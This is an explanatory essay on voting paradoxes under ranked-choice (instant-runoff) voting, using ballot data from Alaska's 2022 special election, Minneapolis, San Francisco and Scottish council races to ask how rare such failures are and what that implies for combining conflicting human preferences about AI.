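# Voting paradoxes under ranked-choice voting, how rare they are, and what that means for combining conflicting preferences about AI

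## How instant-runoff voting works and how it can go wrong

Ranked-choice voting is a family of voting methods in which people rank candidates in order of preference instead of choosing just one. In the United States, the term nearly always means instant-runoff voting (IRV), which counts first choices, eliminates the candidate with the fewest, transfers each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it, and repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots still in the count. San Francisco has used IRV for local offices since 2004, and Maine has used it for federal elections and state primaries since 2018. New York City first used it for its primaries in 2021, and Alaska followed in August 2022. Alaskans have since voted twice against returning to single-choice ballots, most recently in November 2026 by 53.5% to 46.5%, according to unofficial figures in *Alaska voters reject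 ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026).

When voters can mark only one name, two similar candidates can split their supporters and let a third win, even if most people like the third less than either. IRV is appealing because ranking lets a voter back a long shot and still have a say once the long shot is out. Its defects are less obvious, partly because finding them requires the full set of ballots, not just the official totals. They are a standard topic in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Two of them matter most here. IRV can eliminate the candidate who would have beaten every rival one on one, and it can make a candidate who would have won lose because they gained support.

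### Majorities, cycles and Condorcet winners

Every ranked method starts from a preference profile, a table showing how many voters gave each ranking. With m options there are m! possible complete rankings, so three options allow six and five allow 120. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) formally defines a voting rule as a function that takes a profile of any size and returns a single winner. Two rules can return different winners from the same profile, and much of the theory is about when this happens.

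Let N(A, B) be the number of voters in a profile who rank A above B. A majority prefers A to B, head to head, when N(A, B) is larger than N(B, A), regardless of where those voters rank the other options. An option that wins every such comparison is the Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. An option that loses every one is the Condorcet loser. A profile has at most one of each.

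Some profiles have neither. Suppose one voter ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, and it occasionally happens in real elections. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, tabulated the ballots from a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis. Among the final three candidates, Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beats Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. IRV elected Worlobah, although more voters preferred Gordon to Worlobah. Any winner would have faced the same objection, because each of the three loses to one of the others.

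Cycles and Condorcet failures are different, though people often confuse them. A Condorcet failure occurs when a Condorcet winner exists but the voting rule elects someone else. The Minneapolis race was not a Condorcet failure, because it had a cycle and therefore no Condorcet winner. A different rule would have avoided a Condorcet failure, but a cycle comes from the voters' preferences and remains however the ballots are counted. Condorcet completion methods elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and have a procedure for choosing a winner when there is a cycle. Minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method are the familiar ones, and Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, added another by adapting PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. They note that the established methods all pick the same winner except when the majorities cycle. In a cycle, each method has to overrule some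 majority, and the methods differ in which one they overrule.

IRV usually elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, but it is not guaranteed to. The best-documented exception is Alaska's first statewide use of IRV.

### The Alaska count of August 2022

In 2022, Alaska held a special election to replace Don Young, its only member of the US House, who had died in office. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich III. The Alaska Division of Elections describes the state's IRV rules on its page *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022). Unless someone has a majority of first choices, officials remove one candidate per round until two remain. A ballot that ranks none of the remaining candidates becomes inactive, or "exhausted", and doesn't count in later rounds.

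The state also published the cast vote record, a file of the rankings on every scanned ballot, so anyone can examine the votes behind the official totals. The figures below come from the full ballot table that McCune and Graham-Squire published in a later article for general readers. Voters did not have to rank all three candidates. Ranking two in effect puts the third last, so the table counts those ballots as complete rankings. That leaves nine kinds of ballot: six complete rankings and three that name only one candidate.

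| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | Peltola | 27,070 |
| Begich | Peltola | Palin | 15,478 |
| Begich | – | – | 11,262 |
| Palin | Begich | Peltola | 34,078 |
| Palin | Peltola | Begich | 3,659 |
| Palin | – | – | 21,237 |
| Peltola | Begich | Palin | 47,419 |
| Peltola | Palin | Begich | 4,647 |
| Peltola | – | – | 23,733 |

Begich had 53,810 first choices, Palin 58,974 and Peltola 75,799. No one had a majority of the 188,583 ballots, so Begich, who was last, was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,070 went to Palin, 15,478 went to Peltola, and 11,262 had no other candidate marked and so didn't count in the final round. Peltola won by 91,277 to 86,044. Her total was a majority of the ballots in the final round but only 48.4% of those in the first.

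On the same ballots, Begich beats both Palin and Peltola head to head. Against Palin, he gets 53,810 votes from people who ranked him first and 47,419 from those who ranked Peltola first and him second, and wins 101,229 to 63,621. Against Peltola, he gets the same 53,810 votes plus 34,078 from people who ranked Palin first and him second, and wins 87,888 to 79,458. He was therefore the Condorcet winner, but IRV eliminated him in the first round.

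(Anyone checking these numbers against Graham-Squire and McCune will find 93,052 to 79,558 for the contest with Peltola. That is a slip: the larger figure adds in Palin's first choices where Begich's belong. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, worked from a tabulation that matches the state's official totals and got 87,859 to 79,451. The few dozen ballots between the two counts come from ambiguities in how officials processed some ballots, and they change nothing.)

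A more serious doubt concerns the 21,237 people who voted only for Palin. They expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola, so they are missing from that comparison, and they outnumber Begich's margin of 8,430 votes. About 70% of them would have had to favour Peltola to reverse the result. Among the Palin voters who did give a second choice, about 90% chose Begich. Those who ranked only Palin may well have had different preferences, but the difference would have had to be very large to put Peltola ahead.

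Begich lost because too few voters ranked him first, although many ranked him second. Of the Palin and Peltola voters who named a second choice, 91% named him, but the count never reached those second choices because Palin and Peltola both made the final round. This is usually called a centre squeeze, in which a broadly acceptable option is eliminated because it has few first choices. "Centre" here means the centre of that electorate's opinion, wherever that lies. The three candidates can be placed on a line, with Begich between Peltola and Palin. Voters have single-peaked preferences if each voter likes the candidates less the further they lie from that voter's favourite. With three candidates, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. Alaska came close, since only about 6% of the voters who ranked at least two candidates put Begich last.

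Single-peaked preferences cannot produce a cycle. Leaving ties aside, there is always a Condorcet winner, and it is the favourite of the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. But this option may get few first choices if it has close neighbours on both sides, because only voters nearer to it than to either neighbour rank it first. IRV can therefore produce a Condorcet failure even when preferences are single-peaked.

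IRV does offer a weaker guarantee. It never elects the Condorcet loser, because a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest will lose the final round to whoever else is in it. Clelland notes that the Condorcet loser in Alaska was Palin, who reached the final round and lost. Begich would also have lost under the state's old rules. McCune and Graham-Squire find that a first round of single-choice voting followed by a runoff would have elected Peltola too. When the same three candidates ran again that November, along with a minor fourth candidate, Peltola was the Condorcet winner and the failures did not recur.

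### One election, several paradoxes

The August ballots also show a spoiler effect, in which removing one or more losing candidates changes the winner. If Palin is removed and the ballots are otherwise unchanged, Begich beats Peltola. This seems absurd, because voters prefer both Begich and Peltola to Palin, yet her presence switches the winner from Begich to Peltola. Every Condorcet failure involves a spoiler effect, since removing everyone except the Condorcet winner and the actual winner reverses the result. But a spoiler effect can also occur without a Condorcet winner, as in the Minneapolis race, where Gordon beats Worlobah if Arab is removed.

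An upward monotonicity failure occurs when raising the winner on some ballots, while keeping the other candidates in the same order, makes the winner lose. Graham-Squire and McCune change 6,000 of the Palin-only ballots to rank Peltola first and Palin second. Peltola gains 6,000 first choices, but Palin drops to 52,974, below Begich, and is eliminated first. Her remaining ballots heavily favour Begich, so he wins.

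A group of voters can also get a result it prefers by not voting. Mohsin traces this no-show paradox to the theorists Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams. Peltola won in Alaska, but if 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home, Palin would have fallen narrowly behind Begich, and Begich would have won.

| | Actual count | 6,000 Palin-only voters rank Peltola over Palin | 5,400 Palin–Begich–Peltola voters stay home |
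|---|---|---|---|
| Begich, first choices | 53,810 | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Palin, first choices | 58,974 | 52,974 | 53,574 |
| Peltola, first choices | 75,799 | 81,799 | 75,799 |
| Out first | Begich | Palin | Palin |
| Final round | Peltola 91,277, Palin 86,044 | Begich 87,888, Peltola 85,458 | Begich 82,488, Peltola 79,458 |

The bottom rows of the table show that the changed ballots have a common effect, which is to change the order of elimination. In each round, IRV decides whom to eliminate by counting only the top surviving name on each ballot. Peltola was going to reach the final anyway, so 6,000 more first choices would not have helped her in the first round. But taking them from Palin would have put Begich in the final instead, and Peltola beats Palin but loses to Begich. The voters who stayed at home would have had the same effect, because their votes for Palin were keeping Begich,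 their second choice, out of the final.

Peltola loses by gaining support if between 5,165 and 8,429 Palin-only voters move to her. Palin led Begich by 5,164 first choices, so if fewer than that move, Begich is still eliminated and Peltola wins. If more move, Palin is eliminated and Peltola faces Begich in the final. She was losing that contest by 8,430 votes, but each convert adds one vote to her side, so she wins again once 8,431 have moved. At exactly 5,164 or 8,430 there is a tie, which Alaska law settles by lot. The same limits apply to the voters who stay at home, because each of them takes one vote from Begich in the final. There is no such upper limit if Palin's supporters rank Begich first instead. Graham-Squire and McCune observe that 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have elected Begich by putting him first, and that it would also have worked if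 all 34,078 had done so. Theorists call this compromise voting, and it is the only manoeuvre here that a voter might plausibly have thought of at the time.

*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also shows how much the result depended on the order of elimination. It treats the Alaska ballots as a population to poll, draws 500,000 random samples at each of a range of sizes, and runs IRV on every sample. In samples of fewer than about 50 ballots, the most frequent winner is Begich, who finished third in the real election. Palin's chances improve for a while as the samples grow, from about 25% with 10 or 20 ballots to about 28% with 150 or 200. Neither result is possible in an unbiased poll of a two-candidate race, where more data can only favour the true winner. With three candidates, the outcome depended on two margins of about three percentage points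 each: Palin's lead over Begich in first choices and Peltola's lead over Palin in the final. A small sample often puts Begich ahead of Palin in first choices. Palin is then eliminated, and Begich usually beats Peltola, whom he led by more than five points in the full set of ballots.

In their earlier paper on the election, *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) attribute the combination of paradoxes to a close race with unusual politics, in which two Republicans, one of them unusually polarising, split the vote in a Republican-leaning state. Closeness is a major factor in monotonicity failures generally.

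The no-show paradox cannot occur under single-choice plurality voting or the Borda rule, which scores each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to each other option. Both rules add up points, so a ballot that ranks B above A can never help A overtake B. Mohsin notes that every Condorcet completion method can produce the paradox on some profile, though not when preferences are single-peaked. IRV can produce it even then, and in Mohsin's simulations it does so more often as the number of options grows. The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows, roughly, that no method based on rankings is free of every defect, so choosing a method means deciding which defects to risk, considering how often they occur.

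### Winning by losing support

Monotonicity can also fail in the other direction. In a downward failure, a losing candidate wins after being ranked lower on some ballots, with the other candidates left in the same order. This could not have happened with the Alaska ballots. Palin loses to both rivals head to head, and ranking her lower cannot improve either result, so she would still lose in the final round. Begich already had the fewest first choices, and ranking him lower could not give him more, so he would still be eliminated first.

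Graham-Squire and McCune give a real example, the 2020 election for the District 7 seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. Seven candidates ran. With three left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and most of Nguyen's transferable ballots went to Melgar, who beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370.

Engardio had more votes than he needed to survive that three-way round, but he lost the final to Melgar. On the same ballots, he would have beaten Nguyen by 18,169 to 16,563. Suppose 800 people who ranked Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar third had liked Engardio a little less and put Nguyen ahead of him.

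| | Actual count | 800 voters move Engardio below Nguyen |
|---|---|---|
| Engardio, votes with three left | 14,119 | 13,319 |
| Melgar, votes with three left | 11,652 | 11,652 |
| Nguyen, votes with three left | 10,855 | 11,655 |
| Next out | Nguyen | Melgar |
| Final round | Melgar 18,561, Engardio 16,370 | Engardio 17,369, Nguyen 17,363 |

Melgar misses the final by three votes, and Engardio wins it by six. This outcome depends on the number of voters being very close to 800. Nguyen has to make up 797 votes to pass Melgar, but each voter who helps also cuts Engardio's lead over Nguyen in the final by two, so the example works only with 798 to 802 such voters. A tabulation that differed by a few dozen ballots, as the two Alaska tabulations do, could shift that range or eliminate it. The example meets the definition of a monotonicity failure, but it is about as slight as one can be, which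 matters when a tally counts failures like it alongside Alaska's.

In San Francisco, the Condorcet winner among the last three candidates won. Melgar beat Engardio in the final round and would have beaten Nguyen by 16,889 to 14,171. A monotonicity failure and a Condorcet failure can happen together, as they did in Alaska, but either can happen without the other.

### From electorates to disagreements about AI

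These definitions also apply outside public elections. A profile can hold the rankings of people paid to compare a chatbot's answers, of citizens asked how an AI system should behave, or of companies and governments choosing among proposals for governing it. When they disagree, some rule has to combine their rankings into a decision, whether someone chose that rule deliberately or it came with the software. The largest body of evidence on how such rules behave comes from elections. Todd and Volić alone examined nearly 2,000 ranked-choice elections and more than 20,000 internet polls. Among the American elections on record, counts like Alaska's are rare. How much that should reassure anyone combining conflicting views about AI depends on why they are rare.

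## The case that the failures are too rare to matter

Researchers who have examined ballots from hundreds of ranked-choice elections mostly treat counts like Alaska's as exceptions. So does FairVote, an American organisation that campaigns for ranked-choice voting. Both can accept that IRV can reject a Condorcet winner or punish a candidate for gaining support, because they argue only that most of IRV's defects hardly ever occur in recorded elections. They are writing about public elections, but the argument extends easily to AI. If hundreds of contests between people who really disagree produce only a handful of failures, a company that has to reconcile conflicting views about its chatbot could reasonably choose a rule for its simplicity and focus on other problems.

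### Failure rates in 182 American elections

Graham-Squire and McCune, the source of the Minneapolis and San Francisco ballot tables above, collected ballots from as many American single-winner ranked-choice elections for public office as they could, from 2004 to 2022. They used only the 182 elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. Of these, 41 were in New York City, 32 in San Francisco, 26 in Minneapolis and 21 in Oakland. Most were for city office, and a few were for state or federal office.

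They then used programs to search the ballots for the failures already described and some related ones. In a truncation paradox, some voters would have done better by ranking fewer candidates; not voting at all is the extreme case. In a compromise failure, some voters could have changed the result by compromise voting, as Palin's supporters could have in Alaska. The last row of the table counts elections in which the winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast.

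| Failure | Elections | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet failure | 2 of 181 | 1.1% |
| Spoiler effect | 3 of 182 | 1.6% |
| Upward monotonicity failure | 3 of 182 | 1.6% |
| Downward monotonicity failure | 2 of 182 | 1.1% |
| Truncation paradox, including no-show | 1 of 182 | 0.5% |
| Compromise failure | 7 of 182 | 3.8% |
| Winner without a majority of all ballots | 95 of 182 | 52.5% |

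(The last rate is slightly off: 95 of 182 is 52.2%.)

Excluding the failures in the last row, only eight elections had any failure, and four of those had only a compromise failure. The remaining failures occurred in Burlington's 2009 mayoral race, San Francisco's District 7 race in 2020, Minneapolis's Ward 2 race in 2021 and Alaska's special election. The two Condorcet failures were in Burlington and Alaska. The denominator in the Condorcet row is 181 because the Minneapolis race had no Condorcet winner.

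The failure rate depends on which elections are counted. A candidate with a majority of first choices beats everyone head to head and wins at once, so none of these failures can occur. Graham-Squire and McCune left such elections out and estimate that there were easily 100 of them. Adding 100 would lower the Condorcet failure rate to 0.7%. Similarly, an earlier study by Graham-Squire and Zayatz, cited in McCune and Graham-Squire's *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023), found one upward monotonicity failure, which is 0.7% of the 135 IRV elections it covered but 2.7% of the 37 that went to a second round. Including first-round wins makes sense for measuring how often elections go wrong, but excluding them is more useful for choosing a rule for occasions when people disagree enough for the rule to matter, which is closer to the situation with AI.

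Two failures are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the 181 elections were independent draws from some larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from roughly 0.1% (one in 1,000) to 4% (one in 25), which is wide enough to affect how much the failures matter. The monotonicity figures are just as fragile. In their Scottish paper, the same two researchers put the American rates at 2.2% upward and 1.6% downward, up from 1.6% and 1.1%. A single extra contest would account for both increases. One possibility, from their list of known cases, is a 2022 school board race in Oakland that failed in both directions.

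The search for Condorcet failures was complete, because a program can compare every pair of candidates. Monotonicity failures are harder to rule out. When there are more than three candidates, or some voters leave candidates unranked, no known test settles whether an election has one. The programs instead try changes to the ballots that would alter the order of elimination, and check whether the winner changes in a paradoxical way. This can prove that a failure exists but not that there is none. Spoilers pose a similar problem in large fields. Minneapolis had 35 candidates for mayor in 2013, so there are billions of combinations of losers to remove, and the programs tried only some of them. The true counts of monotonicity failures and spoilers could therefore be higher than the published ones, though the same programs have found many failures that nobody had noticed before, most of them in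 Scotland.

### Monotonicity in Scottish council elections

McCune and Graham-Squire searched 1,079 Scottish council elections from 2012 to 2022 for monotonicity failures, in what was at the time the largest such study of real ballots. All but 30 elections filled several seats at once by the single transferable vote (STV), the multi-winner relative of IRV. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, which is just over a quarter of the votes when there are three seats. Votes above the quota pass to the voters' next choices at a reduced value. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, as under IRV. With one seat, the quota is a majority and STV is the same as IRV.

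They found at least one failure in 62 of the 1,079 elections (5.7%). Upward failures occurred in 23 elections (2.1%), downward failures in 17 (1.6%) and no-show paradoxes in 39 (3.6%). Nine elections had a failure that only multi-seat counts can have, in which a candidate loses but would have won if there were fewer seats. Many elections had more than one kind of failure. Eight of the 17 downward failures count only under a looser definition that Graham-Squire and McCune devised for ballots naming a single candidate.

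Some of these failures depend on very few votes. In a Shetland ward in 2017, a candidate named Campbell reached the quota of 299 with exactly 299 first choices. One of those ballots ranked Valente second and Westlake fifth. If that voter had stayed home, Campbell would have won a seat one round later, the transfers would have gone differently, and Valente would have taken the seat that went to Westlake. By voting, this person helped elect their fifth choice instead of their second.

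Only 30 of the Scottish elections were single-seat contests using IRV, and one of those had a failure, which is too little evidence to estimate a useful rate. In that election, a by-election in Perth, the winner would have lost with 151 extra supporters. The multi-seat results do show that counting by elimination seldom fails this way in real elections, and the rate of upward failures is close to the American rate. These rates are low compared with most theoretical estimates, which depend on assumptions about how voters rank candidates.

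### Whether voters could exploit a failure

Graham-Squire and McCune also argue that voters could hardly ever exploit the opportunities for strategic voting that monotonicity, no-show and compromise failures create. This argument does not depend on how often the failures occur.

They illustrate this with the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington. With three candidates left, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy 92,208 and Goings about 77,400. Goings was eliminated, and McCarthy narrowly beat Bunney in the final. Bunney's supporters who preferred Goings to McCarthy could have elected Goings by ranking Goings first, but only if between about 14,800 and 26,500 of them did so. Goings would still have been eliminated if fewer had switched, while any more would have eliminated Bunney and left McCarthy to beat Goings. These voters would have had to foresee that Bunney would lose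 the final, estimate the gaps between the three candidates, and get the right number of people to switch.

On the same ballots, McCarthy beats both rivals head to head, so IRV elected the Condorcet winner and a successful manoeuvre would have prevented that. A compromise failure means that some group of voters could have got a result they preferred by voting differently. It does not necessarily mean that the actual result was bad, which matters when reading the table because compromise failures have the highest rate in it apart from the last row.

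Graham-Squire and McCune think voters might have seen a chance to vote strategically in only one of the elections, Alaska's special election, because Palin's supporters had good reason to expect her to lose to Peltola in the final round. Those supporters apparently did not act on it. Even in the November rerun, when voters had the August result as a better guide than any poll, Palin finished about 5,000 first choices ahead of Begich.

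The argument is convincing for large electorates, in which nobody controls thousands of ballots or knows how everyone else will vote. It would be weaker for a few companies or governments ranking proposals, since they might know each other's preferences well. It also doesn't apply to Condorcet failures, which can occur even when everyone votes honestly.

A similar objection applies to monotonicity. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) points out that a paradox may happen by accident and leave no trace. For example, Peltola might once have had enough support among Palin's voters to eliminate Palin and lose to Begich, and then won because some of those voters cooled on her. Nobody could tell from the ballots. The paper calls this a clear weakness of IRV, and a failure can indeed do harm without anyone intending it. But this possibility does not make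 failures more common. A winner can have benefited from losing support only if regaining it would make her lose, which is an upward failure. The 1.6% in the table already includes such cases.

### Ballots that run out

The last row of the table is the one serious exception to IRV's good record. In the FairVote post *Alaska election results show ranked choice voting continues to work well*, Otis writes that winners "always have a majority of votes in the final round". This is true only because the final round excludes exhausted ballots, and the 95 winners in the table do not have a majority when those ballots are included.

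One cause is the limit some places put on how many candidates a voter can rank. Minneapolis, for example, allows only three, however many are running. Winners fell short of a majority of all ballots in 57 of the 72 elections where such a limit prevented a complete ranking, and in 38 of the 110 where voters could rank everyone. The lowest winning share was 24.3% of the ballots, in a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. No winner had less than 42.2% where voters could rank everyone.

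New York's limit of five rankings did less damage in the 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, which had 11 candidates. According to the New York City Board of Elections' *Official Ranked Choice Rounds*, Zohran Mamdani started with 469,642 first choices (43.82%) and beat Andrew Cuomo 573,169 to 443,229 in the final round. Mamdani's first-choice count and percentage imply about 1.07 million ballots, so his final total was roughly 53.5% of them.

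Whether a shortfall matters depends on why voters leave candidates unranked. Graham-Squire and McCune note that voters who rank only one or two candidates may be indifferent among the rest, in which case no method can give any candidate a majority. They still advise IRV's advocates to stop promising that it guarantees majority winners.

Short ballots also affect the other failure rates, because researchers have to decide what a blank means. Graham-Squire and McCune treat all unranked candidates as tied for last, as with the Palin-only ballots in Alaska. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, analyse real ballots both as cast and with the missing rankings filled in proportionally. This choice could change the Condorcet winner in a close race, and it could matter a good deal in Scotland, where seven candidates stand on average and the typical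 voter ranks about three. McCune and Graham-Squire suspect that short ballots are one reason they found so few downward failures there, since a ballot that ranks few candidates leaves little room to move one down.

### How often a Condorcet winner exists

IRV can miss the Condorcet winner only in elections that have one. Todd and Volić checked how often one exists in three collections of ballots. In the American collection, 28 elections were for officers of the American Psychological Association and the rest were for public office.

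| | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 328 (100%) |

Of the 1,936 elections, 16 (about 0.8%) had no Condorcet winner. In Todd and Volić's internet polls, typically of a few dozen people, the figure was 26%. Even in the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze agreed on who won, leaving aside two ties. BallotRank chose someone else in most of these elections, which Todd and Volić regard as an advantage because the method uses more of the information in the ballots.

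These figures do not show how often IRV elects the Condorcet winner. The Scottish elections could provide little evidence on this, since nearly all of them used STV to fill several seats.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys instead of ballots to look for cycles in a much wider range of countries. Their data cover 253 national elections in 59 countries, with 424,413 respondents who rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference, and compared every pair. They found no cycle at the top in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for groups the survey had under-represented.

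Barbaro and Kurella also tested how much this result depended on sampling luck by redrawing each survey 10,000 times from its own respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no redraw produced a cycle. Cycles were also about as rare when they placed unrated parties last and when they instead replaced each missing rating with the party's median.

They explain the result with a close three-way contest in the Netherlands in 2017. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks. The first two margins were only 15 and 8, but a cycle in which D66 still beat GroenLinks would require reversing both, so that the VVD beat D66 and GroenLinks beat the VVD. The only strict ranking that helps with both reversals puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about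 50 people gave it. Sixteen more of them would be enough to create the cycle, but redrawing the sample at random would also bring in people with other rankings, most of which either cancel the effect or help with only one reversal.

That ranking is rare because it puts the party in the middle last. About 80% of the Dutch respondents had single-peaked preferences over these three parties. Barbaro and Kurella find the same pattern more generally, with respondents rating a party lower the further it seems from them on the left–right scale. Cycles can be rare even when preferences don't fit perfectly on a line. In about half of the elections, it took three underlying dimensions to describe the ratings adequately, and cycles were still almost absent. It was enough that few people ranked the middle option last. The rarity of cycles can carry over to disagreements about AI only if those disagreements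 have a similar structure, which counting ballots does not create.

Some of the evidence conflicts. Barbaro and Kurella cite a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections, most of which had no party that strictly beat every other. All of them had a weak Condorcet winner, a party that no other party beats. That is very different from widespread cycles, but it suggests that the near-perfect figures depend partly on how researchers handle ties and uncertainty.

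The Dutch case also shows why a low rate of cycles doesn't guarantee that IRV will elect the Condorcet winner. In 2010 the Condorcet winner was D66, which was only the sixth-largest party, with 7% of the vote. The Netherlands does not use IRV, and transfers might have lifted D66 in a national IRV count, but a party that starts with so few votes is at obvious risk of a centre squeeze.

### How often IRV misses the Condorcet winner

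Todd and Volić discuss two elections in the American collection, Burlington and Alaska again, in which the Condorcet winner lost. If there are no others, IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 534 of 536 contests, a failure rate of 0.4%. That is lower than Graham-Squire and McCune's 1.1% because the collection is larger and the failures are the same two. FairVote's *New York City cast vote record* reports that the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner are the same in 99.8% of ranked-choice elections. It does not give the number of elections, but if there were two failures, the total would be about 1,000 and would have to include many contests that were never in doubt.

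IRV also picked the right winner by Condorcet's standard in the New York primary. FairVote's analysis of the full ballots finds that Mamdani would have beaten each of the other candidates head to head. But Cuomo, the runner-up, did not have the next broadest support. The analysis finds that Brad Lander and Adrienne Adams would both have beaten him, although they were far behind him in first choices. Lander and Mamdani had endorsed each other, and a campaign had urged voters to rank several candidates other than Cuomo, so some of the support for his rivals was deliberately coordinated.

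Alaska's November 2026 elections cannot yet be added to the record. The Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026) still listed them as unofficial on November 12. FairVote has run its own preliminary counts of the races for governor, House and Senate, but its announcement, *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026* (Mantell, 2026), gives no head-to-head results.

The broadest claim comes from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, a research and education group that Volić directs. In 2024 and 2025 its researchers ran several voting methods on about 4,000 sets of real ranked ballots, roughly half of them from political elections. They concluded that IRV and Condorcet methods perform best, that the two agree overwhelmingly often, and that choosing between them makes little practical difference. They slightly favour IRV for logistical and pragmatic reasons.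 The political elections, like the nearly 2,000 that Todd and Volić examined, come from the United States, Scotland and Australia, so the two studies very probably overlap heavily. Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections overlap with the same American collection. The larger studies therefore provide less independent confirmation than they seem to, and the number of known American Condorcet failures has stayed at two.

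The institute also ran simulations, which were a little less favourable to IRV. *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (McCormick, 2025) reports that in more than 60 million simulated elections, Condorcet methods were "the most resistant to the spoiler effect". The size of that advantage depends on how the voters are modelled. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier model, based on survey data, in which Condorcet methods favoured moderate candidates more than IRV did. That model assumed, among other things, that every voter knew exactly where the candidates stood, and the advantage shrinks when the simulated voters are more realistic.

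Defenders of IRV can add that when it fails, it seldom elects a very bad candidate. IRV never elects the Condorcet loser. It can elect the weakest of three candidates by other standards, and McCune and Wilson studied how often it does. Suppose six voters rank A over B over C, eight rank B over C over A, four rank C over A over B, and one ranks C over B over A. C is eliminated first with five votes, and A beats B by 10 to 9. But A has the lowest Borda score of the three, and 13 of the 19 voters prefer C to A. In most of McCune and Wilson's models, IRV elects such a weak candidate at most 5% of the time, and in real elections it rarely does. The main exception is an extremely polarised electorate. In some models of such electorates, more than 20% of IRV winners were the candidate furthest from the voters on average. When voters rank all three candidates and have single-peaked preferences, IRV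 cannot elect the candidate ranked last by the most voters.

IRV also looks good against the method it usually replaces. *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far Have Produced Condorcet Winners* (Landsman, 2017), written for FairVote, makes this case with 138 elections in four cities around San Francisco. IRV elected the Condorcet winner every time. In seven of the elections, another candidate had the most first choices and would probably have won under single-choice voting. However, 27 of the winners had no opponent and another 29 had only one, so no voting method could have gone wrong in those elections. Only 46 elections lacked a first-round majority, and no failures in 46 elections is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 8%. The first reason Landsman gives for IRV's good record is that most elections are not very close. The two leading candidates were within five points of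 each other in the first round in only 11% of these elections.

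## The case that rarity only reflects lopsided contests

An overall failure rate averages elections that could never have gone wrong with ones that easily could. In *Closeness Matters*, Miller (2017) thinks this average is misleading. He quotes an estimate that, if the whole United Kingdom voted by a method like IRV, a monotonicity failure would occur less than once a century. His own calculations from five general elections suggest that about nine English constituencies per election would have been vulnerable to such a failure, all of them among the few where three parties each had at least a quarter of the vote.

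If he is right, the rates of 1% or 2% that Graham-Squire and McCune found in American elections are averages over many contests with zero risk and a few where the risk may be one in three. Anyone combining conflicting views about AI would then need to know how often those views split three ways, and the average over mayoral and council races would be a poor guide.

### The 25% threshold

Suppose there are three options, X, Y and Z, and every voter ranks all of them. Under IRV, Z is eliminated first and X beats Y in the final. Extra support can then hurt X only by changing its opponent from Y to Z. For that to happen, X has to take enough first choices from Y to put Y behind Z. If Y and Z start with y and z first choices, this requires more than y − z ballots.

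X then has about x + y − z first choices, which equals n − 2z because x + y = n − z. If this exceeds n/2, X has a majority and wins at once, so a failure requires n − 2z < n/2, or z > n/4. Z must also beat X head to head on the original ballots, because raising X cannot improve Z's result against X.

Miller proves that these two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Z still wins the new final even though X might have to convert some voters who preferred Z to X. X can start with the Y voters who already rank X second. Converting them doesn't reduce Z's vote in the final, since their ballots would have gone to X anyway. If they run out before Y falls behind Z, all of Y's remaining ballots rank Z second. About z of those ballots are left when Y falls behind Z, so Z finishes with about 2z votes, a majority because z is more than n/4.

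With three options and complete ballots, every upward monotonicity failure involves an IRV winner X that beats the runner-up Y but would lose head-to-head to Z, the option eliminated first. If Z also beats Y, then IRV has eliminated the Condorcet winner. If Y beats Z, there is a majority cycle. So an upward failure always comes with a Condorcet failure or a cycle. The converse also holds whenever Z has more than a quarter of the first choices.

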